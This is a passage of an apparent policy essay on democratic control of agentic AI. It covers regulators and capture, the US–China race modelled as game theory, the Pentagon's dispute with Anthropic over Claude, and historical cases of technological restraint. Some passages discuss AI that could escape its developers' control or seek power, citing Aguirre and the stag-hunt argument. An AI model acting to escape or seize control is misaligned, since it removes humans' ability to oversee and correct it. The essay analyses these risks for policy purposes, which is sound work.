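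Consulting them was reasonable, because they know best how a test might go wrong. But outsiders can't tell whether the edits corrected technical mistakes or weakened the review. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. It could do the same for a voluntary framework, leaving out details that would help attackers.

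A regulator that never refuses an application may be captured, or companies may be submitting only what they know it will accept. To tell the difference, a legislature could have a second team review a random sample of approvals without knowing the first decision. It could also make officials wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they supervised. A fixed levy could fund the regulator, so that no company can threaten to withdraw its money.

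### When governments misuse their control

A government that can stop dangerous agents could also use that power to punish companies the president dislikes. It could approve its friends' products quickly and delay its critics' products. It could refuse permission for agents that help opposition parties register voters, or require every agent to steer users toward official news. It could also restrict private agents while using much more powerful ones to watch its own citizens.

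Americans already argue about whether abuse like this is happening. The administration says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Critics can point to its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and to the unpredictable oversight that five senators complained about in August. Outsiders can't check either side's account while the government keeps its standards private. The clearest sign of abuse would be different treatment of two similar products, with no published reason, after one developer supported the government and the other criticised it.

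Four safeguards would make such abuse harder, though each has a cost.

Courts can overturn a decision that breaks the law or has no supporting evidence. But they are often slow, and a developer gains little from winning after a year if its model is obsolete by then. Legislators could set a deadline of, say, 30 days for a first ruling. Companies will sometimes sue only to delay a rule they dislike, so a safety order should normally stay in force during the case.

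Fixed, staggered terms of office protect regulators from dismissal. If a board has seven members who serve seven-year terms, and one term ends each year, a new president would need about four years to appoint a majority. This protection may be weaker in practice in the United States, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent bodies while they challenged their dismissals. Staggered terms also weaken democratic control, since voters who elect a new president to change AI policy would have to wait about four years for a new majority.

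The regulator should publish its standards before it judges any product and publish its reasons after each decision, so that competitors, journalists and voters can compare decisions. If publishing the reasons would reveal how to attack a system, a committee with members from both parties could read them in confidence instead.

Expiry dates force a government to justify a power again. They are most useful for emergency orders against a particular company, which should end within weeks unless someone outside the executive renews them. They are riskier for general rules, because the senators and president who can block a new law can also block a renewal. For example, Roll Call reports that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped to hold up the long-term renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

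### Whether voters will keep their leverage

These safeguards all depend on a government having some reason to listen to its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly weaken that reason, even if no AI system rebels and nobody stages a coup.

One argument starts from the observation that states serve people both because people have explicit control, such as voting, and because states need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

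AI could reduce the state's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can live on taxes from AI profits and has less to gain from educated, contented citizens. If they also do much of the policing, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order, and the state can predict and stop protests early. If they draft and interpret the laws, citizens may struggle to understand the rules they live under. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and need little from their people. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the state does.

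The pressures also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on changing policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. This is a particular problem for democratic control of agentic systems, because the systems themselves would reduce the public's power to control them. For example, dockers who strike against automation today can close a port, but a strike would cost the port's owner almost nothing once agents and robots can do the work.

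Kulveit and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off, and they reply that this was true while economies and states still needed human participation. The second is that people would notice and stop the process, and they reply that each remedy depends on something that is also weakening. For example, citizens might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the state.

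When the paper came out, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its owner intended. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and defend their interests. He worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power.

The comparison with oil is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers.

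Norway's democracy and pensioners' rights are serious objections to the idea that people who stop working must lose their political power, but both fit the claim that timing matters. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and pensioners won their rights in states that needed workers and soldiers. These cases suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but not that people could build them later from a weak position. The 2026 elections suggest that American voters are still in a strong position, since they defeated the industry in the contest where it spent the most and backed nearly every local limit on data centres.

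In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Legislators can partly avoid this problem by creating the power to regulate agents now and deciding how strictly to use it as they learn more.

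The law's limit on unapproved payments may be foolish in five years, so it should come up for review. But the regulator, its right to inspect companies and the citizens' power to set its risk limits should not lapse automatically, because if Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters might be too weak to win them again.

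## Dealing with rival countries and the military

A legislature can slow its own country's AI companies but not another country's. If the United States held back its frontier developers for a year and China didn't, China's companies might end up with the best agents and its military with the best weapons. According to Landemore and Tang, "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American AI companies and officials use against binding regulation.

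The argument that regulation would weaken a country against its rivals is more convincing for some rules than for others. A law against letting agents set rents would hardly weaken a country in a contest with China, and it would also apply to Chinese agents sold in that country. A one-year pause in training could weaken it far more. The argument therefore applies mainly to limits on how capable the best systems become and on how armed forces use them.

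### Two games with different remedies

In game theory, the pessimistic version of this race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell of the table gives invented values for the result, first for country A and then for country B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is sure its rival will slow down still gains by racing.

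Enforcement helps because, if racing carried a penalty of 2, each country would do better to slow down regardless of what the other did. No court can fine a great power, so the penalty usually has to come from the rival's response. A country that breaks an agreement gains 1 in the year it races alone, then loses 2 in every later year because its rival is racing too. The threat of that response works only if the rival notices in time and a year's lead isn't enough to secure a permanent win.

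The more hopeful version is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to slow down if B slows down, and to race if B races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A slows down if *q* is above two-thirds.

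What A needs is assurance, meaning good evidence that B is slowing down. Suppose A thinks B is as likely to cheat as to comply. Inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and would never accuse B wrongly. If they find nothing, the probability that B is complying rises to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

That is enough for A to slow down. Inspectors who would catch cheating half the time would bring A exactly to the two-thirds threshold, so they need to catch it more often than that, but not every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a clean report would make no difference unless it was part of a system of penalties.

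### Which game the AI race is

Landemore and Tang describe companies racing each other within a country while governments race each other. The race between governments is the companies' best excuse for not slowing down. Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, because everyone would gain more from slowing down together than from a brief lead that could end in disaster even for the leader.

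Whether the race between two countries is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether racing alone is worth more to a country than slowing down together. Suppose racing alone gives a country a lead worth *v* but raises the chance of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would do it harm *L*. The race is a stag hunt if *pL* is greater than *v*. If the harm is 100 times the value of the lead, the dividing line is an extra risk of 1%. A government that puts the extra risk at 5% is in a stag hunt, and one that puts it at 0.1% is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments disagree in this way, the one with the lower estimate will race, and the other will race too once it realises this.

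Landemore and Tang's argument would be stronger if the leading country might be unable to control what it built. Aguirre argues that AI with superhuman abilities across the board "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it", in which case winning the race is worth little. Their argument would also be stronger if a lead were likely to be short or have limited military use. A few months' lead in coding agents is worth much less than a lead that lets a country disable its rival's missiles, but Aguirre thinks governments privately expect an advantage on that scale. Finally, the two countries gain little by slowing down together unless the extra time makes systems safer.

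Better safeguards reduce *p*, so a country that becomes confident of controlling its systems may come to prefer racing alone. Safety research could therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although the race would also be less dangerous.

The stag hunt plausibly describes a race to build systems that could escape their developers' control, but it is less convincing for ordinary commercial agents. In the earlier model of two competing companies, each earned 50 if both held back, but either could earn 58 by making its product more agentic while the other held back. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, which needs an enforceable rule.

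### What assurance exists in late 2026

Landemore and Tang want both verification and a trusted witness. Arms control shows why verification matters. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

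Inspectors of AI development could also track physical resources such as data centres, chips and electricity use. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Checking how agentic a country's systems are would be far harder, because an operator can remove an approval step in minutes. An international agreement would therefore work better for slowing the training of frontier models, and most limits on agency would have to come from national law.

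The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that the Chinese statement gave few details.

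In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement goes further than the one President Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

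A channel for two rival governments to report AI incidents to each other could stop one from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But it relies on each government's own account of what happened, so it provides no independent verification.

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI, along with a global dialogue between governments. The panel could serve as a witness, but it can't inspect anything, and its mandate excludes military uses. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing its members in February 2026, so at least one of the two main rivals doesn't accept it. The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose as a witness doesn't exist yet.

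Treaty proposals go much further than anything governments have accepted. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, first under national law and later under international agreements like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The research institute MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it leaves out national defence. In a UN committee vote in November 2025, 156 countries supported further work toward an agreement on autonomous weapons, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against.

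Democracies also give rivals some assurance unintentionally. Chinese officials can read American bills, court orders and company prospectuses, and would soon learn if Congress repealed a limit. A public law is therefore better evidence of restraint than a president's promise. But American officials know much less about what happens in China, so the United States gives China more of this evidence than it gets back.

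### What China does about agents

China already regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. This is close to approval regulation, though its main purpose is political, and content must reflect "core socialist values". The rules don't cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, which is also the largest gap in the American proposals.

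China's government mostly encourages companies to move faster on agents. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A month later, a safety framework issued under the guidance of the national internet regulator warned that people could lose control of AI. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and the largest banks not to install OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on office computers. At about the same time, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that built on OpenClaw.

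China's position on weapons is similarly mixed. In 2018, it told UN negotiators that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon counted only if it was impossible to stop once it had started. Neither China nor the United States signed a declaration on military AI that 35 countries supported at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

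The claim that any American rule gives an advantage to a country with no rules is therefore wrong. But this record doesn't show that China would join a slowdown. China's strictest rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, and its economic plans depend on wider use of agents. A government that cares so much about control might well accept limits on systems that nobody could control, but that is a guess about its motives, and another country would want inspections before relying on it.

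### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments buy agentic systems as well as regulate them. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow more agentic uses of its model, Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

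In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second implied that it was essential.

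Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The ban on contractors was the bigger threat, because $200 million is little more than one day of Anthropic's recent revenue. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

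Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The table also draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | An older law on military purchasing | A broader supply-chain security law from 2018 |
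| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was a risk | Nothing showed that it would sabotage its model | Its control over how Claude behaves could be a risk, even with good motives |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It worried that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

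On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases.

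### What Congress decided and what it left open

The democratic argument for the government's side is that voters elected the president who appointed Hegseth, but have no say over Anthropic's managers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. If every contractor could decide which lawful operations to support, elected officials would have less control over the armed forces.

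That argument depends on who decides what is lawful. Congress wrote the two supply-chain laws, but it had set no general rule on whether an AI system may select and kill people without human approval. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. "All lawful uses" therefore left much of the decision to Hegseth. If Anthropic had won the argument, its managers would have made the decision instead. Either way, elected representatives would not have debated the question and voted on it.

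The dispute also changed developers' incentives. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Chan and colleagues expected democratic control to counter the pressure to build more agentic systems, but here an elected government penalised a company for limiting its systems' agency. Other developers now have a reason to leave such limits out of their contracts, even if their managers share Anthropic's doubts.

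### Budgets, reports and limits on weapons

Congress has a better chance of deciding these questions in the annual defence authorization act than in a separate AI bill. It has passed the defence act every year for more than six decades, while single senators blocked three AI bills in September. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act in June. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version, but the full Senate had not passed the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

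The Senate committee's draft would write the requirement for human judgment into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons would need:

- human supervision and a way to intervene or shut the system down
- fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- records of how the system selected its targets
- realistic testing against enemies who adapt

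The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

These rules could still permit very agentic weapons, because the power to intervene is weaker than a requirement to approve each strike. If a system selects 100 targets an hour, one supervisor has 36 seconds to review each. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The draft also relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.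 The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong limits in the final act.

Congress has more power when it controls funding than when it sets a vague standard. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year, and Congress can refuse to fund a particular weapon or release the money only after the weapon passes a test. It can also withhold money to obtain information. In December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over video of attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon, so lawmakers may need this leverage again.

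Parliaments elsewhere have similar powers over budgets, but some have left military AI out of their main AI laws. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company could therefore face strict rules under the Act when it sells an agent to a hospital, but not when it sells one to an army.

### What secrecy does to these checks

Legislators can't control a programme they don't know about. Committee members may see secret budgets and reports, but they usually can't tell voters what they learned, so voters can't judge how well the committee supervised the armed forces.

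Secret interpretations of a law can also change what counts as lawful. In 2001, Congress passed a law that let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Officials and a secret court later interpreted it as permission to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. One of the law's main authors, Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, said he had never intended this. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. If a contract allows an AI agent to do anything lawful, what the agent may do could depend on a similar secret interpretation.

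Some information could be public without helping an enemy. The Pentagon could publish how many autonomous weapons it has approved, how many exceptions it has granted, and how many incidents have killed civilians or its own troops. Congressional committees could receive the technical details in confidence. Congress could also require the government to publish any legal interpretation that extends surveillance of Americans, even if the operations remained secret.

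### The case for speed in defence

Waiting for human approval can get people killed in war. Ships and air defence batteries have had automatic modes for decades because people react too slowly to some incoming missiles. A drone that needs its operator's approval to act is useless if jamming cuts the link between them. Courts take this kind of urgency into account. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, saying it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict.

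Speed also makes mistakes harder to stop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

Some uses require faster decisions than others. Shooting down a missile that will hit a ship in 20 seconds leaves no time for approval. There is usually time when choosing which people to kill over a week-long campaign, or when searching the records of millions of citizens. Congress could authorise automatic defence in advance, limited to particular targets, places and periods, and require human approval for most attacks on people. It could let commanders suspend that requirement in an emergency if they reported the suspension within 48 hours and ended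 it after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a similar timetable for sending troops into combat, and presidents of both parties have found ways around it.

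## Judging whether control has changed what is built

Democratic control does what Chan and colleagues hoped only if companies build and release less agentic systems than they otherwise would have. Holding a consultation does not achieve this by itself, and neither does passing a law on AI agents, because the law could prove as easy to get around as the War Powers Resolution.

It is hard to know what companies would have built without a given law. If agents ask for approval more often after it takes effect, customers may have wanted that anyway. The law may also have worked even if systems become more agentic, because they might have become even more so without it. A company could also sell cautious products while using much more agentic ones internally.

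Nobody has yet measured whether democratic control has changed which AI systems are built, but democracies have tried to hold back other technologies. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Because the project looks for successes, it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it works.

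### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the government to funding a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and American officials feared for the country's prestige, exports and aircraft industry. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a 1970s case history put online by Princeton University, compares the contest to an arms race. Officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature but saw no way to escape the competition. Airlines ordered 122 of the American planes, according to HistoryLink.

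The public objected mainly to sonic booms, the explosive noise that a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole route. In a 1964 test, the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months and received more than 15,000 complaints. William Shurcliff, who campaigned from home in his spare time, sent newspapers maps of the areas where people would hear the booms. By 1970 the airliner was an election issue. The 1971 figures in the table come from Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* and other roll calls in the same database.

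| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House approves the year's funding | 176–172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate rejects it | 52–41 |
| 18 March 1971 | House removes $134 million for prototypes | 217–204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate refuses to restore the money | 51–46 |
| 12 May 1971 | House votes to revive the project | 201–195 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate removes the revived $85.3 million | 58–37 |

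By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs.

Congress kept funding the project for years after the institute whose market estimates Kennedy used had found "no economic justification" for it. Public opposition made members reconsider, but *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the weak economics settled the matter.

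Concorde gives some idea of what would have happened if Congress had voted the other way. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it and only 14 aircraft entered service, partly because of bans on supersonic flight over land. Congress therefore prevented an American prototype, but probably not a large fleet.

The United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, after surveys in which people objected to the noise, as Maharishi (2026) recounts in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. In June 2026 the aviation regulator proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard. A noise limit rewards manufacturers for building quieter aircraft, but a ban on speed does not. A rule on AI agents could likewise limit the harm they do, though companies might then comply without making them less agentic.

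### Austria's finished reactor

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The result was 50.5% against, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. In December, parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a referendum approved one, and the plant has never run.

The owners had a strong incentive to start the reactor because they had already paid for construction, and fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Economics can't explain the result, so this is the clearest of the four cases of a public vote stopping a technology. The vote is weaker evidence that most Austrians opposed nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

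Neighbouring countries went ahead with their own reactors, and Austria has imported some of their electricity. Austria lost the money it had spent on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant and had to get the power elsewhere, partly from coal.

Germany's later decision to give up nuclear power gives a better idea of how much harm such restraint can do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing half the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year. If those figures are right, the closures did far more harm than they prevented, and a successful limit on AI agents could do the same.

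Voters have sometimes had to defend a decision against building a technology. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its plants. A government elected in 2008 began planning new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. France's government announced its nuclear programme without public or parliamentary debate, and the country gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The contrast fits the idea that public decisions affect what is built, although France also had little oil of its own, which gave it another reason to build reactors.

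### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, because several member governments refused to allow any. In January 2015, the European Parliament voted 480 to 159 to let countries ban growing these crops for reasons other than safety. By October, 17 countries had opted out, along with regions such as Scotland and Wallonia. In Switzerland, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium in 2005, which parliament has extended repeatedly.

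French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of an insect-resistant maize in 2007 and none in 2008, after the government banned it. In Spain, which had no ban, the area grew from about 75,000 to 79,000 hectares. French farmers had evidently found the crop worth planting, so the ban explains the drop rather than poor economics.

Seed companies and farmers had a good deal to gain from genetically modified crops. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) found that the crops raised yields by 22% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. The United States, Brazil and Argentina grew them, and Europe buys their modified soya to feed its animals. Across Europe, both the law and the market discouraged modified crops, because supermarkets had already removed modified ingredients from their own brands.

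The restrictions also changed what at least one company developed. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing modified crops solely for European farmers. Europe lost some research, but BASF continued to develop crops for the Americas and Asia.

### American limits on encryption

The failed attempt concerned encryption software. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1993, the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities decode them with legal permission.

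Both policies failed. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Few people bought phones with the Clipper Chip, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export controls.

Banks and online shops needed encryption and had no substitute for it, and foreign companies could sell it if American ones couldn't. US export controls still led American firms to build deliberately weak versions for sale abroad. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using this weak encryption. The government had weakened legitimate products without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to get it.

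It is less clear that democratic control failed. Congress never voted for the Clipper Chip, and 80% of Americans opposed it in a 1994 Time/CNN poll, so the policy's collapse was what most of the public wanted.

### Whether a technology has a substitute

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that cases like nuclear power are weak evidence about AI, because a country can easily give up nuclear power and burn coal or gas instead. They think the real test is a technology with unique abilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They expect agents that replace whole jobs to be just as hard to resist. Their company, Mechanize, wants to automate the entire economy, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

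The four cases fit quite well with the argument that restraint is easier to sustain when a substitute exists. In the three cases where restraint held, airlines had ordinary jets instead of supersonic ones, Austria had hydropower and coal instead of nuclear power, and European farmers had conventional seed instead of genetically modified seed. Encryption had no substitute, and efforts to restrict it failed.

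In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Some of those states were protected by a nuclear-armed ally, which was a partial substitute for having their own weapons. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether a state gave up a technology because of its risks or because it seemed too expensive.

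Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If a society gives up a technology, they can say that its advantages weren't decisive. They do something like this with human cloning, which they acknowledge as an apparent counterexample but set aside because cloning would take decades to bring a competitive advantage. A fair test would require stating in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive and how long a delay counts as restraint.

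Their point about substitutes is still useful, because less agentic systems are substitutes for more agentic ones. An agent that asks before paying a bill does nearly the same job as one that doesn't, so a rule requiring it to ask has a good chance of lasting. The rule would be much harder to keep for an agent that defends a computer network against attacks lasting seconds. Governments can also improve the substitute, as in Drago's example of subsidising renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels.

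### What is different about AI

Maas lists several conditions that helped past restraint and that he thought were weaker or absent for AI. They include a long development period with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He was writing in 2022, and public aversion is much stronger now. Four other differences affect how far the historical cases apply:

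- **Speed.** Congress had eight years to reconsider the supersonic airliner, and nobody had finished a prototype by the end. A comment on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Legislators therefore have less time to act before customers and investors depend on the product.
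- **Ease of copying.** Brazilian farmers planted smuggled modified soya for years before their government legalised it, and seeds are much harder to copy than software. A ban on a downloadable model, unlike a ban on one that stays on its developer's servers, would be more like the encryption controls than like Austria's decision on a power station.
- **General use.** A supersonic airliner does one thing, and most voters would never have flown in one. Agents have thousands of uses, so a general limit would cost many more people something they value. But legislators can also restrict one use and leave the others alone, much as Europe restricts growing modified crops while importing them as feed.
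- **Concentration.** A few companies build the most capable models, so inspectors know where to look. The same was true of Boeing, but its home state's two senators used their committee positions to protect the project for years.

Funding may matter as much as any of these. The airliner needed new public money every year, so it ended when the House and Senate couldn't agree to keep funding it. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so development continues if the House and Senate can't agree on AI.

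### Four indicators for agents

A legislature that wants to know whether its rules are working could follow four indicators.

| Indicator | Sign that control is working | Data in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' consequential actions that need a person's approval | It rises compared with similar products elsewhere | Partial: Anthropic has published how often users of one product approve everything automatically |
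| Gap between internal and public release | Models used inside the company become less agentic too, and the delay before release doesn't grow | Very little in public: California receives confidential summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Split of research money between more and less agentic designs | The less agentic share rises | Public grants such as LawZero's, but no comparable breakdown from frontier developers |
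| Moves to other jurisdictions | Few products, staff or computers move to places with looser rules | The best of the four: regional release dates, company filings and Epoch AI's tracking of large data centres |

The second indicator is the most important for judging whether a law has changed what companies build as well as what they sell. If the agents a company sells need approval for more actions while those it uses internally need approval for fewer, the law has protected customers but left development much as it was. To check this, regulators would need to know when each model entered internal use and what it may do there without permission.

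Research money is the hardest to classify because a system that only makes predictions can become part of an agent, as Scientist AI's designers accept, and research on controlling agents may help companies sell more of them. A regulator should define the categories before asking companies for figures, or they will choose the definitions that suit them.

Companies' moves are easy to observe, but it is hard to tell from them whether a company has changed what it builds. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. This kept the models from Europeans but didn't show that Meta had built anything differently. BASF's move was more informative because the company also said which crops it would stop developing.

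### A before-and-after comparison

Suppose one country requires agents to get approval before payments and deletions, and a similar country has no such law. The invented figures below are for new agents released in each market in the year before the law and the year after.

| | Regulated, before | Regulated, after | Unregulated, before | Unregulated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new agents | 200 | 130 | 160 | 104 |
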